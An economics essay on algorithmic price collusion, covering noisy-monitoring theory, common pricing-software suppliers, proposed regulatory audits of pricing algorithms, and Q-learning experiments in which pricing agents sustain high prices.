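A low rent index does not reveal which landlord cut its rent, so any punishment must fall on both. This limits their average profit, however patient they are. A low reading occurs with probability p when neither landlord cuts and q when one does. To deter a cut that brings in 5, a low reading must therefore cost each landlord at least 5/(q − p) in later profit. Because low readings occur even when neither cuts, each landlord loses at least 5p/(q − p) per period on average. They can average no more than 9 each if q is 0.6 and no more than 7.5 if q is 0.3, which correspond to collusion indices of 0.75 and 0.375. Noisier data can therefore lower prices even where they do not rule out coordination.

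The ceiling disappears if public information helps identify which player deviated. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain nearly any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, even if they see only a noisy public signal of one another's actions. Their central condition is that deviations by different players must produce different patterns of signals. The players can then punish only the one that appears to have deviated, for instance by letting a rival undercut it for a while. The rival gains some of the profit that the punished player loses, so the group loses less overall.

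An index with only two readings cannot satisfy that condition. The formal version in the later *Erratum* requires at least three possible outcomes when both landlords can affect the signal. A web page that lists each seller's name and price easily satisfies the condition. By this reasoning, a public list of named prices can help a cartel more than a confidential industry average can.

Sales figures can also identify the culprit, but sellers may find them harder to use. *Collusion Under Monitoring of Sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2004) analyses markets where prices are secret and quantities are public, as they were in the lysine and vitamins cartels. It shows that punishing every firm equally cannot sustain any collusion in these markets, but that collusion can work if firms that sell more than their quota compensate the others. Two pricing agents that read public data cannot make such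 payments, and managers who arranged them would be making the kind of agreement that competition law already forbids.

### Faster repricing with noisy data

When prices are visible, faster repricing makes coordination easier, because a price cut stays profitable for less time. With noisy signals, it can make coordination harder. Suppose a month of rent data gives a false-alarm rate of p = 0.1 and a probability of detecting a cut of q = 0.6. If the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from day to day, then at the same false-alarm rate q falls to about 0.3 with a week of data and about 0.16 with a single day. Landlords who react every week can average at most 7.5 instead of 9. Those who react every day cannot keep rents high at all, and at 10 percent interest, choosing a rarer alarm would not change that.

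The landlords could collect a month of data before reacting. But each would see the data as it came in, and after three good weeks it could cut its rent, knowing that the month as a whole would probably still look normal. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of collusion under imperfect monitoring with flexible production*, prove a strong result of this type. Two firms that sell identical goods and compete in quantities cannot collude at all if noisy news arrives continuously, without sudden events, and they can respond to it quickly. Payments between the firms do not help. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested the idea in a laboratory market with noisy prices by varying how long players had to wait before changing their output. Fast reactions did not give colluders their usual advantage.

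Coordinating through noisy monitoring is even harder when there are many sellers. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) uses Green and Porter's market to bound how far firms can move from competitive behaviour when they see only a noisy price. The bound is proportional to δ/(1 − δ) times the square root of (log n)/n, where δ is the discount factor and n is the number of firms. Going from 10 firms to 10,000 makes the bound about 16 times tighter, but raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it 11 times looser, so patience can offset much of the effect of numbers. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) similarly find that when noise affects each player separately, large groups cannot cooperate if monitoring carries too little information per player relative to how quickly players discount the future.

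These results do not help buyers in a market with posted prices, because the agents there see one another's exact prices and can react within minutes without false alarms.

### Where secret discounts make the rule matter

The rule is most useful in markets where the price a customer actually pays is secret. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) was the first paper to treat cartel enforcement as a problem of information. A seller that can break an agreement secretly will earn more by doing so, and its partners must judge from incomplete evidence whether it has. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the partners to a gambler who suspects a loaded die. If 15 losses in 50 rounds would be normal, 20 could be bad luck, but 400 losses in 1,000 rounds would be too many for luck to explain.

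A secret discount is more likely to be discovered when more customers receive it. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a rival hears about any one discount. If a seller gives the discount to 100 customers, the chance that a rival hears of at least one is 63 percent, and with 1,000 customers it is almost certain. Stigler remarked that nobody had found a way to advertise a price cut to many customers without any rival noticing. He therefore expected collusion to work against small buyers even where large buyers were getting secret discounts. A shop that posts one price for thousands of visitors is like Stigler's seller with many small customers, so keeping its private data from rivals hides very little.

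Public tenders reveal even more about rivals' prices. Stigler wrote that when a government opens sealed bids in public and names each bidder, it provides "the ideal instrument for the detection of price-cutting". Bidding agents in such a market could see every rival's price while fully complying with the public-information rule.

With large private contracts, sellers have to infer discounts from the customers they lose. Stigler gave an example with ten sellers and 100 buyers, in which a buyer normally stays with its supplier nine times out of ten. A secret price-cutter can raise its sales by about 50 percent before anyone has good reason to suspect it if each seller watches only its own customers, but by only about 29 percent if the other nine pool their information. A public-information rule forbids this sort of pooling, and in Stigler's example that nearly doubles the reward for secretly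 cutting prices. The exact figures depend on how unusual a loss of customers must be to make a seller suspicious, a threshold Stigler chose for convenience.

Stigler's evidence from real markets was weaker. In 1939, American buyers of the eight steel products he examined got average discounts from list price ranging from 0.9 percent on cold-finished bars to 8.8 percent on cold-rolled strip. Discounts were larger for products whose prices varied more between buyers. Stigler took the variation as a sign of poor market knowledge and concluded that poor knowledge encouraged price-cutting. But bigger discounts would produce more variation anyway if some buyers got them and others did not. He had more direct support from a very large steel buyer that refused to tell the survey what it paid, because it feared that publication would expose its suppliers' concessions.

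Suppose the landlords' only public evidence of a secret rent cut is an index with p = 0.1 and q = 0.2. They cannot keep rents high on that evidence, however patient they are. If a software supplier tells each of them the terms of the other's new leases before the next month's rents are set, they need a δ of only 5/9 to keep rents high. A rule restricting them to public information would therefore prevent coordination in this case. Agri Stats supplied data of this kind, because the meat processors sold under contracts with secret prices and its reports were less than two weeks old.

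All three parts of that example are necessary. If the landlords posted the rents they really charged, hiding the leases would accomplish nothing. If vacancies or the public index gave a clear enough signal, the landlords could do without the leases, though they might earn somewhat less. The private data must also show the discounts, since hiding each landlord's repair bills from the other would not make a rent cut easier to hide. Some restrictions on data can even help sellers, because in some models a cartel does better when it knows less.

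### Keeping prices high and getting them there

The main objection to this argument is that it shows sellers could keep coordinating once they had started, but not that they would start. Classical theory mostly takes the arrangement as given and deals with whether it would survive. Stigler begins his analysis after the firms have agreed on their prices. Green and Porter say that an unspoken understanding is logically possible, but that their scheme is complicated enough, and needs enough coordination, that it is natural to assume an explicit agreement. The sellers would have to settle on a trigger price, the length of a price war and the output for normal times.

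The theory also allows far too many equilibria to predict which one sellers will reach. A and B could charge high in every period, or low in every period. They could also take turns undercutting each other for an average of 8.5, which requires less patience than a steady high price (δ has to be only 4/9). Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem covers all of these and every average in between, as long as each seller gets more than 6 and δ is close enough to 1. Two managers with different patterns in mind would start punishing each other immediately.

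*A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2011) models sellers who don't communicate and only partly understand each other. They all know that rivals will at least match a price increase, but not who should raise prices first or how high to go. The sellers still raise prices and overcharge their customers, but prices stay below the best level the sellers could have sustained with a full understanding.

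The equilibria in the noisy models also require players to know a lot. *Folk Theorems, Second Version* points out that these equilibria often depend on players knowing exactly how likely each signal is after each action, which is seldom realistic. Green and Porter likewise assume that firms have an accurate idea of their rivals' costs, which an agent restricted to public information could well lack. Private data might therefore help sellers find an equilibrium even where public prices are enough to maintain it.

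A learning agent doesn't have to work any of this out in advance. If undercutting leads to low profits a few rounds later, the agent lowers its estimate of what undercutting is worth, as in the Q-learning example, even if it knows nothing about its rival's costs. It may also do things that equilibrium theory rules out. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (Wang and Ye, 2026) gave Q-learning agents different amounts of information about demand, and the effect on profits was the reverse of what the theory predicted. Public prices can be enough for two sellers patient enough that δ ≥ 5/9, but only experiments can show whether learning agents that see nothing else end up coordinating.

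## The case for controlling the algorithm or the outcome instead

When ten competing hotels buy pricing software from the same supplier, one company designs the rule behind all ten prices, whatever data the software uses. Joseph Harrington, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, considers this shared design a danger in itself. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* (2025), he argues that a supplier may have a reason to recommend high prices even if its customers neither ask for them nor know about them. He adds that some recently proposed remedies don't account for the benefits of better pricing and might not prevent the harm.

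Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, describes three ways such software can hurt buyers. The hotels could fix prices through the supplier, they could exchange information in a way that weakens competition, or the supplier could harm buyers on its own. A public-information rule directly stops only the information exchange.

### What a common supplier would charge

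*An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington, 2024) models the supplier's choice. As a numerical example, suppose there are many hotels and each sells D − p + 0.5r rooms a night, where p is its own price and r is the average price of the others. D is 120 on busy nights and 80 on quiet ones, which are equally common, and an occupied room costs the hotel 20. Only the software can predict which nights will be busy. Without it, every hotel charges the competitive price of 80 every night.

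The most a supplier can charge a hotel is the difference between what the hotel earns with the software and without it. Suppose each hotel decides independently whether to subscribe. Charging more on busy nights and less on quiet ones makes a subscription more valuable, because only subscribers know which nights are which. Raising all subscribers' prices would not add to that value, because a hotel that stayed out would gain as much from its rivals' increases as a subscriber would. The supplier therefore leaves the average price at 80 but makes prices vary more than they would if each hotel had equally good software of its own.

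Now suppose the hotels agree to subscribe only if the others do. Each compares its profit if they all subscribe with its profit if none do, so the supplier can charge for everything the group gains from higher prices. The supplier then earns the most by setting hotel prices as a cartel would.

| If every hotel uses such software | Busy night | Quiet night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hotel designs its own | 93 | 67 | 80 |
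| One supplier, independent subscriptions | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| One supplier, agreed subscriptions | 130 | 90 | 110 |

These results are milder than Harrington's warning. Without an agreement, the supplier sets prices too high on busy nights and too low on quiet ones, but adds no general markup. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) finds the same when hotels can reject a recommended price and the supplier can stop serving those that do. Harrington and Ortner disclose that a defendant in a lawsuit over such software had retained Harrington, though nobody connected with the lawsuit funded or reviewed the study.

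The prices in the table do not depend on where the software gets its information. A supplier that predicted busy nights from concert dates and public holidays could obey a public-information rule and still recommend all of those prices. If it needed the hotels' pooled bookings to predict busy nights, the rule would prevent the prediction, and the hotels would go back to charging 80 on quiet nights and leave more rooms empty.

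But better software can also help a cartel. A hotel that leaves the cartel can undercut the others, but it can no longer tell busy nights from quiet ones. Harrington finds that the more useful the software is, the higher the markup a supplier can add before hotels start to leave. A data rule that made the software less accurate might therefore weaken a cartel that depended on it.

### Telling an agreement from a popular product

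Harrington proposes a test for whether hotels agreed to subscribe or did so independently. If half the hotels subscribe under an agreement, subscribers charge 90 on average and the others charge 81. Subscribers' average price rises to 110 as the rest join. Without an agreement, both groups average 80 however many subscribe. An investigator could therefore compare prices across places or periods with different shares of subscribers. American courts call this kind of circumstantial evidence a "plus factor". The Economic Policy paper *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* suggests combining it with other evidence under Article 101, the European Union's ban on cartels.

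Plaintiffs have relied on a different plus factor, arguing that no company would give confidential data to a supplier that also serves its rivals unless the rivals had promised to do the same. Harrington disagrees, because better pricing can be worth the fee even if no rival subscribes. A hotel that receives only a recommended price also learns almost nothing about the data behind it. He would find it more suspicious if a contract took effect only once enough competitors had signed, or if the fee fell as more of them did.

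The test needs prices and the share of subscribers in each market, which plaintiffs can sometimes get from public sources. With access to the software, an investigator could also change the share of subscribers and see how the recommendations respond. In the example, when the share rises from half to all, hotels that subscribe independently raise their price from 93 to 100 on busy nights and cut it from 67 to 60 on quiet ones, so their average price stays at 80. Under an agreement, both prices rise.

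Real data would be harder to interpret, because hotels may subscribe fastest in cities where demand is already growing, and rising demand would push up prices without any agreement. The test also doesn't work when each hotel has built its own learning agent, because there is no common supplier.

### Information that comes from learning itself

In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) object to information bans for a more basic reason. They prove that agents can generate useful information about each other just by learning well. The game of Chicken shows what they mean by "useful". Two players, A and B, each choose whether to yield or push.

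| | B yields | B pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 2, B earns 7 |
| **A pushes** | A earns 7, B earns 2 | A earns 0, B earns 0 |

Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes other than "both push" at random, with equal probability, and privately tells each player only its own part. If A hears "push", it knows that B will yield, so pushing earns 7 and yielding would earn 6. If A hears "yield", B is equally likely to yield or push, so yielding earns 4 on average and pushing would earn 3.5. A does best by obeying in both cases, and so does B. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

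A earns (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average by following the mediator. If A ignored the mediator, it would average 4.67 by either always yielding (2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2) or always pushing (2/3 × 7). The recommendation raises A's average payoff by 0.33 a round because it carries information about B.

An information-value-free equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations add no value, because every player has some fixed action that would earn at least as much as following them. For example, if A and B each independently yielded with probability 2/3, both would average 4.67 and the condition would hold. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition.

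Learning agents have no mediator, but an agent's own choices can carry the information a mediator would provide if it tends to push just when its rival yields. Hartline and colleagues consider agents with no "swap regret", meaning that an agent could not have raised its long-run payoff by replacing every use of one action with another. They pair any such agent with a smooth learner, which shifts gradually toward actions with slightly higher payoffs. They prove that for every sufficiently long run, there is a game in which the record of play stays at least a fixed distance from every information-value-free equilibrium. The agents exchange no data, and each sees only the payoffs its own actions produced or would have produced.

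A simplified version of the proof shows where the information comes from. For 500 rounds, action 1 earns 0.5 per round, action 2 earns −1 and action 3 earns 0. For the next 500, they earn −1, 1 and 0. No fixed action earns more than 0 in total. An agent that must never have swap regret has to use action 1 for the whole first half, since it can't know that the payoffs will change. In the second half, it can use action 1 for at most 250 rounds before its total from that action turns negative, and it must use action 2 for the rest. It therefore earns at least 250 by adapting to the change. When the change comes from a rival that is also learning, adapting to it means using information about the rival.

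Hartline and colleagues conclude that trying to suppress every implicit exchange between algorithms, as they think recent American statutes and bills do, would also suppress good learning. This is a stronger objection to requiring complete independence than to the public-information rule, which lets an agent learn from its owner's profits. Their theorem also relies on specially built games, a different one for each length of play, which they accept may not be typical. They cite proofs that common learning methods do reach a Nash equilibrium in some pricing games and auctions.

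Valuable information and high prices can also occur separately. Suppose two food vans earn 1 each on different street corners and nothing on the same one. If they swap corners in a pattern both can follow, the pattern is valuable because a van that never moved would earn only 0.5 on average, but neither van is overcharging anyone. Conversely, if sellers A and B from the first payoff table always charge the high price, they earn 10 each, while either would have earned 15 with a fixed low price. Their pattern contains no valuable information by this definition, so banning such information would not prevent the simplest kind of coordination.

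Anagnostides and Zheng extended the theorem beyond smooth learners in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria* (September 2026). They proved that in games with many players, finding even an approximate information-value-free equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which computer scientists expect no efficient method. But they also found that some standard learning methods generate no valuable information while meeting a looser standard, under which an agent only has to do as well as its best fixed action and doesn't have to pass the swap test. A regulator could then require agents to meet this standard and generate no valuable information, provided the standard is strict enough to rule out collusion.

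### Auditing for missed price cuts

Courts tolerate coordination through public prices because it is hard to prove and to remedy. Sethi argues that pricing algorithms help courts overcome both problems. Software can keep a record of its choices, including the probability of each price it might have charged, which no court could get from a manager.

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) use such records to test for swap regret. Their audit takes all the rounds in which a seller charged a given price and estimates how much more it would have earned by charging a different price in those rounds, with its rivals' prices unchanged. If A and B always charge the high price, A's regret is 5 a round, because the low price would have earned it 15 instead of 10. If both always charge the low price, neither has any regret.

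Because the audit holds rivals' prices fixed, a seller can't defend a high price by saying that rivals would have punished a cut. The audit can therefore catch high prices that come from a reward-punishment scheme as well as those from faulty learning. In a 1988 case, Judge Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. One answer is for a regulator to require software that passes the audit.

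Hartline and colleagues explain why comparing a seller with its best fixed price isn't enough. In their example, a seller charges 0.30 to buyers it recognises as unwilling to pay much, and 0.66 to everyone else, the same high price as its rival. No single price would earn it more, so it passes that test. But it could have earned more by charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66, which the swap test detects.

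To run the audit, a regulator needs one seller's prices, sales and price probabilities, and a plausible range for its costs. It does not need the source code or the rivals' records. The regulator uses the rounds in which the software tried other prices to estimate what those prices would have earned, so the software has to try every price occasionally. If there are ten possible prices and each must be chosen at least 1 percent of the time, a seller could comply by picking a price at random in one round out of ten.

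The amount of data required could be a serious obstacle. With those ten prices, the paper's formula requires about 6.8 billion rounds to get the margin of error down to 5 percent of the highest price with 95 percent confidence. A landlord who signs a few hundred leases a year could not supply nearly that many, though the figure is for a worst-case guarantee and a real audit might need far fewer.

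A seller can also pass by acting as though its costs were higher than they are. In the paper's main example, a seller with a cost of 0.10 charges about 0.50 under competition and 0.60 under collusion. The collusive price would be its best response to its rival if its cost were about 0.26, so a regulator who considered a cost of 0.26 plausible would let the seller pass. Hartline and colleagues accept this weakness because regulators already face it with human sellers.

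### Mapping how agents respond

In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) propose an audit that needs no sales or cost data. The regulator freezes the sellers' agents, records what each would charge after every possible combination of last period's prices, and draws an arrow from each combination to the one that would follow it. With two sellers and two possible prices, the graph has only four points.

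| Last prices (A, B) | Next prices, competitive agents | Next prices, punishing agents |
|---|---|---|
| High, high | Low, low | High, high |
| High, low | Low, low | Low, low |
| Low, high | Low, low | Low, low |
| Low, low | Low, low | High, high |

The competitive agents go straight to low prices from all four points. After a price cut, the punishing agents pass through "low, low" before returning to high prices. (With the profits used earlier, one low round is too short to deter a cut, but it keeps the map small.) The punishing agents go directly to their final prices from only two points, and "low, low" is a bottleneck for three points, including itself.

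Eschenbaum and Meylahn took these two measures from the 101 equilibria of a game with three prices and then tested them on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents with fifteen prices. Pairs with higher collusion indices tended to have bigger bottlenecks and fewer direct routes to their final prices. Both correlations were about 0.67 in size, so each measure leaves more than half the variation in the index unexplained. Eschenbaum and Meylahn recommend using the map to choose cases for closer investigation and have no general cutoff for calling a pair collusive.

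The regulator needs access to all the competing agents, because each agent's behaviour depends on which others it is paired with. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn matched agents that had not trained together, the average collusion index fell from 0.65 to 0.14. The regulator must also confirm that the frozen copies are the ones the sellers use. With fifteen prices and one period of memory, the method requires 225 queries for two sellers and 759,375 for five. It doesn't apply to agents that keep learning or choose prices at random.

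It would also miss some collusion. If agents punish a price cut with low prices forever, most of the map leads to low prices and looks competitive, although learned agents rarely behave this way. Stateless agents are a bigger problem. They charge the same price whatever happened last period, so their map has the competitive shape even if that price is high.

### Limits on speed and inputs

A regulator could instead restrict how pricing software works, without judging each seller's conduct. One reason is that sellers who reprice at different speeds can end up charging more than the competitive price without punishing anyone. Suppose only two hotels compete, D is always 100, and hotel A reprices every hour while hotel B reprices once a week. B knows that A will respond to whatever price it posts, so a price cut wins B fewer guests than it would if A's price stayed the same. B's most profitable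 price is about 84, and A's best response is about 81. Both hotels therefore charge more than the competitive price of 80 and earn more than they would at that price.

If both hotels had to set their prices at the same moment once a day, B would lose its reason to charge 84. A regulator would need little more than the times of price changes to enforce this. But the hotels could not respond to a sudden change in demand until the next day, and the rule would hardly hinder a reward-punishment scheme. Sellers would still find out about a rival's price cut within a day if prices are public, and less frequent repricing can even help them coordinate when they see only noisy signals.

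Another design rule would forbid software from reading rivals' prices, even public ones. That would stop A's software from responding automatically to B, but also from undercutting B when B charges too much. A regulator would have to inspect the inputs of every program, and managers could still watch competitors and adjust the software's settings by hand.

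## Whether learning agents coordinate on public prices alone

An agent restricted to public information can still read every price its rivals post. Researchers have tested whether that is enough for coordination by giving learning agents posted prices and no other information about their rivals. The best-known test is the 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, and most later researchers have reused its market, its learning method or both.

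### The founding experiment

Two sellers offer similar products, and customers may also buy nothing. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 2 is the quality of each product, and the 1 is the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 measures how different the products seem to customers, who would switch sellers more readily if it were smaller. Since a unit costs 1 to make, each seller earns about 0.22 per potential customer when both charge the competitive price of 1.47, and about 0.34 when both charge the monopoly price of 1.93. If one seller cuts its price from 1.93 to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.93, the first earns 0.41 and the second 0.20. The sellers therefore face the same dilemma as A and B in the first payoff table, but with more prices to choose from.

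Each agent picks one of 15 evenly spaced prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. It receives the prices both sellers charged in the last round and its own profit. It is not given the demand formula or its rival's costs, sales or profits. Its discount factor is 0.95. Its choices are entirely random at first and become steadily less so. In the version that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, about 67 percent of choices are still random after 100,000 rounds and about 2 percent after a million.

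In each session, the same two agents played each other until neither had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. The average collusion index for a combination was between 0.70 and 0.90, and in the version they examined closely it was 0.85. In 28 percent of those sessions both agents settled on the same price, in 37 percent they settled on two different prices, and in the rest they repeated a short cycle of prices.

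To check whether the agents were simply failing to compete, Calvano and colleagues calculated the best reply to each agent's final strategy. In half the sessions both agents were already playing their best replies, and on average an agent could have gained only 0.2 percent by switching to one. They also tested conditions where coordination should not be profitable. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that agents gave little weight to later punishment, the index fell to 0.16, close to the 0.12 that the spacing of the price list can produce by itself.

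### What happened after a forced price cut

The same study introduced the test in which researchers force one trained agent to cut its price for a single round. When both agents had settled on a price of 1.78, the other agent lowered its own price to about 1.54, however large the forced cut was. In most cases, prices returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. Across all sessions, the agent forced to cut its price ended up worse off more than 95 percent of the time. In the 1.78 example, it lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profits.

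Calvano and colleagues give evidence that the fall and recovery in prices was not just the agents drifting back to a resting point after a disturbance. After a small forced cut, both agents went below the reduced price in the next round before raising their prices again, whereas a drifting system would have started to recover at once. The agent that had made the cut also kept its own price low in that round, although its rival's last price was still high, which makes sense if its estimates already reflected the coming price war. Across the 10,000 combinations, agents that punished more harshly also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.76.

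### More sellers and less tidy markets

Coordination weakened in most of the variations that Calvano and colleagues tried, but it did not disappear.

| Change to the market | Average collusion index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller has half the other's cost | 0.76 |
| Demand varies at random | 0.80 with smaller swings, 0.70 with larger ones |
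| Customers see the products as identical | Above 0.77 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |

The results for three and four sellers matter most for the public-information rule. Calvano and colleagues cite a survey of laboratory experiments in which people often coordinated in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in fours, though some later experiments found more coordination in larger groups. The law on information exchange is based on the assumption that people struggle to coordinate without contact. This evidence mostly supports that assumption for groups of three or more people, but the agents coordinated without contact. Adding sellers also made learning harder, because an agent facing three rivals has more than 750,000 estimates to fill in. When the researchers gave three agents more time to explore, the index rose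 from 0.64 to about 0.75.

Random entry and exit weakened coordination the most. Punishments became mild, and in a sizeable share of cases a price cut was profitable. Calvano and colleagues made these changes one at a time, but a real market might combine four sellers, unequal costs and unsteady demand.

In every version, customers paid the posted price, so the results apply to something like an online shop. They provide little evidence about markets with secret discounts, which the simulated sellers could not offer.

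### Sellers that do not move together

The sellers in this experiment change their prices at the same moment, which sellers rarely do in practice. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion: Q-learning under sequential pricing*, had two Q-learning agents take turns instead, as in Maskin and Tirole's model. Each agent responded only to its rival's current price. With 15 prices, that would reduce the number of states from 225 to 15.

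When the agents had few prices to choose from, they often settled on a constant high price and punished price cuts. With more prices, they increasingly fell into the undercutting cycles that Maskin and Tirole described. The average price during these cycles was still above the competitive level. The cycles were generally not an equilibrium, so at least one agent could have earned more by changing its strategy. Klein notes that petrol prices in some cities follow a similar pattern.

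Taking turns may itself make coordination easier, because each seller is briefly committed to its price while its rival responds. Calvano and colleagues cite theory and laboratory evidence that such commitments help sellers coordinate. Conjeaud and colleagues avoid this problem by letting agents reprice at random times, and they varied the chance that both would reprice at the same time from 0 to 1. When agents could see each other's current prices, they coordinated throughout that range, and more strongly when they repriced together more often. Agents that saw only a rival's average price had to reprice together much more often to coordinate.

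### When the only public signal is the market price

Sellers of electricity or raw materials may see a market price but not what each competitor did to influence it. *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) placed Q-learning agents in such a market, adapted from Green and Porter's model. Two sellers choose quantities q₁ and q₂, and the price is d − (q₁ + q₂), where d is 290 or 310 with equal probability. Production costs nothing. On average, each seller earns 10,000 when they compete and produce 100 each, and 11,250 when they act together as a monopoly and produce 75 each.

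The agents choose their output based only on the last price. If an agent produced 80 and the price was 130, its rival may have produced 80 when demand was weak or 100 when demand was strong. Despite this ambiguity, the agents reached an index of 0.76.

| What the agents see | Constant demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers' last outputs | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Only the last market price | 0.90 | 0.76 |

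Random demand lowered the index by about 4 points when outputs were visible and 13 when they were not. Calvano and colleagues attribute the 9-point difference to poorer monitoring. With demand swings five times as wide, the index was 0.72 for agents that could not see outputs and 0.84 for agents that could. Hiding the rival's choices therefore reduced coordination modestly.

The agents remember only one round, so they cannot count out a price war of fixed length, as the firms in Green and Porter's model do. Instead, they learned to produce more when the last price was lower. A large fall in price therefore led to a sharp rise in output, and as the price recovered, the agents produced less each round until output returned to its old level. As in Green and Porter's model, weak demand could start a price war even when neither seller had changed its behaviour.

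The public-information rule would let agents use the market price freely as long as outsiders could see it too. This experiment also gives some reason to think the results on posted prices extend to agents that choose quantities.

### Twenty-four years of practice

Few researchers dispute that Q-learning agents charge high prices in these simulations. They mostly disagree about whether the simulations resemble anything a firm would do. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) argue that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm's objective. At the midpoint of the settings Calvano and colleagues tested, agents took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. That would take 24 years if the agents repriced every 15 minutes, the interval Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) assume in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, based on Amazon's pricing tool.

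This looks even less sensible given the agents' objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, a dollar of profit 200 rounds from now is worth 0.004 cents today. A firm with that objective would not accept years of random prices in return for coordination at the end.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise well before the agents settle. Firms could also do most of the training in a simulator, where a whole session takes a few seconds of computer time. This would remove the long wait if what an agent learns there is useful against the rivals it later meets.

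Den Boer and colleagues also object to how closely the experiments match the two sellers. Both sellers use the same algorithm, settings and list of possible prices, and they start at the same moment. Both also keep using Q-learning, even though the first alternative pricing rule den Boer and colleagues considered outperforms it. In their view, firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to arrange all this, and competition law already forbids such agreements.

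Some of this matching could instead occur because firms use a common supplier and get the same algorithm, possibly with the same settings, without agreeing with each other. The public-information rule would allow this as long as the supplier used no confidential data. But a common supplier would not explain why firms kept using software that earned less than an alternative.

### What a punishment has to prove

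Other critics question whether the agents are really punishing price cuts. As Conjeaud and colleagues report, Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that Q-learning agents lower their prices after a rival raises its price, just as they do after a rival cuts it. The agents did this even when they had settled on prices below the competitive level.

Responding to price increases does not by itself rule out a punishment scheme. A seller that keeps to an agreed price only while its rivals do would punish a departure in either direction, and Calvano and colleagues had observed that their agents punished every move away from their usual prices. The result for prices below the competitive level is a stronger objection because those agents had no high prices to protect. A fall and recovery in prices is therefore not enough to prove that a threat is keeping prices high.

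A better test is whether undercutting is still profitable after the rival responds. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, it rarely was. Even the best possible strategy would have gained an agent no more than 1.2 percent on average under any combination of settings. This may not hold for all Q-learning agents, because the best deviation was still profitable in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's repeat of the experiment, described earlier.

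Luo and colleagues add to the doubts, as they found no credible threats (punishments that would be in an agent's own interest to carry out) among the pairs of agents they trained. Calvano and colleagues had similarly found that their agents did well against each other at the prices they normally charged, but very rarely had a strategy that was also optimal after every possible departure from those prices.

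*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) provides some evidence that learning agents do collude. Undercutting is more tempting during a boom, because the extra sales a seller wins today can outweigh its losses from a later price war. Ye let Q-learning agents see the current state of demand, and their prices moved over the demand cycle as collusion theory predicts. Agents that were merely failing to compete would be unlikely to follow the same pattern.

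### Too little exploration

High prices might also survive because agents stop experimenting before they discover how much they could gain by undercutting. In Abada and Lambin (2023), agents bought and sold electricity using batteries, knowing only past market prices and their own payoffs, and quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. According to Conjeaud and colleagues, Abada and Lambin attribute such outcomes to this lack of exploration.

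In Calvano and colleagues' market, more exploration mostly raised prices, which suggests that too little exploration doesn't fully explain the high prices. Profits tended to be highest when agents explored a lot and gave little weight to each new experience, although taking either too far reduced profits. With more exploration, both agents also more often played a best reply. With three sellers, more exploration raised the index.

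How agents explore also affects whether they coordinate. In one variation, Calvano and colleagues switched off random choices and gave every price a very high initial estimated value. Trying a price lowered its estimated value, so the agent switched to another until it had tried them all. These agents coordinated almost perfectly. In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, Calvano and colleagues distinguish this mechanical exploration from random exploration in response to Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, and maintain that agents that explore at random learn real punishment schemes.

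Abada and Lambin's explanation may therefore be right for some markets and exploration methods, but it does not account well for the founding experiment, where prices remained high despite extensive random exploration.

### Meeting an unfamiliar rival

An agent trained in a simulator has to deal with a competitor it has never met. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing trained agents with new partners that had trained separately, and the average index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) likewise found that collusive pricing broke down when agents left their training environment. Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe such strategies as "overfit" to the training rival, meaning they work only with the partner the agent trained with.

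Coordination can return if the agents keep learning. In Calvano and colleagues' test, the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the time the original pairs took, at an index somewhat below the original level. Luo and colleagues put the recovery time in earlier studies at roughly 40,000 rounds. At one price every 15 minutes, that is a little over a year, which is slow for a shop but much less than 24 years.

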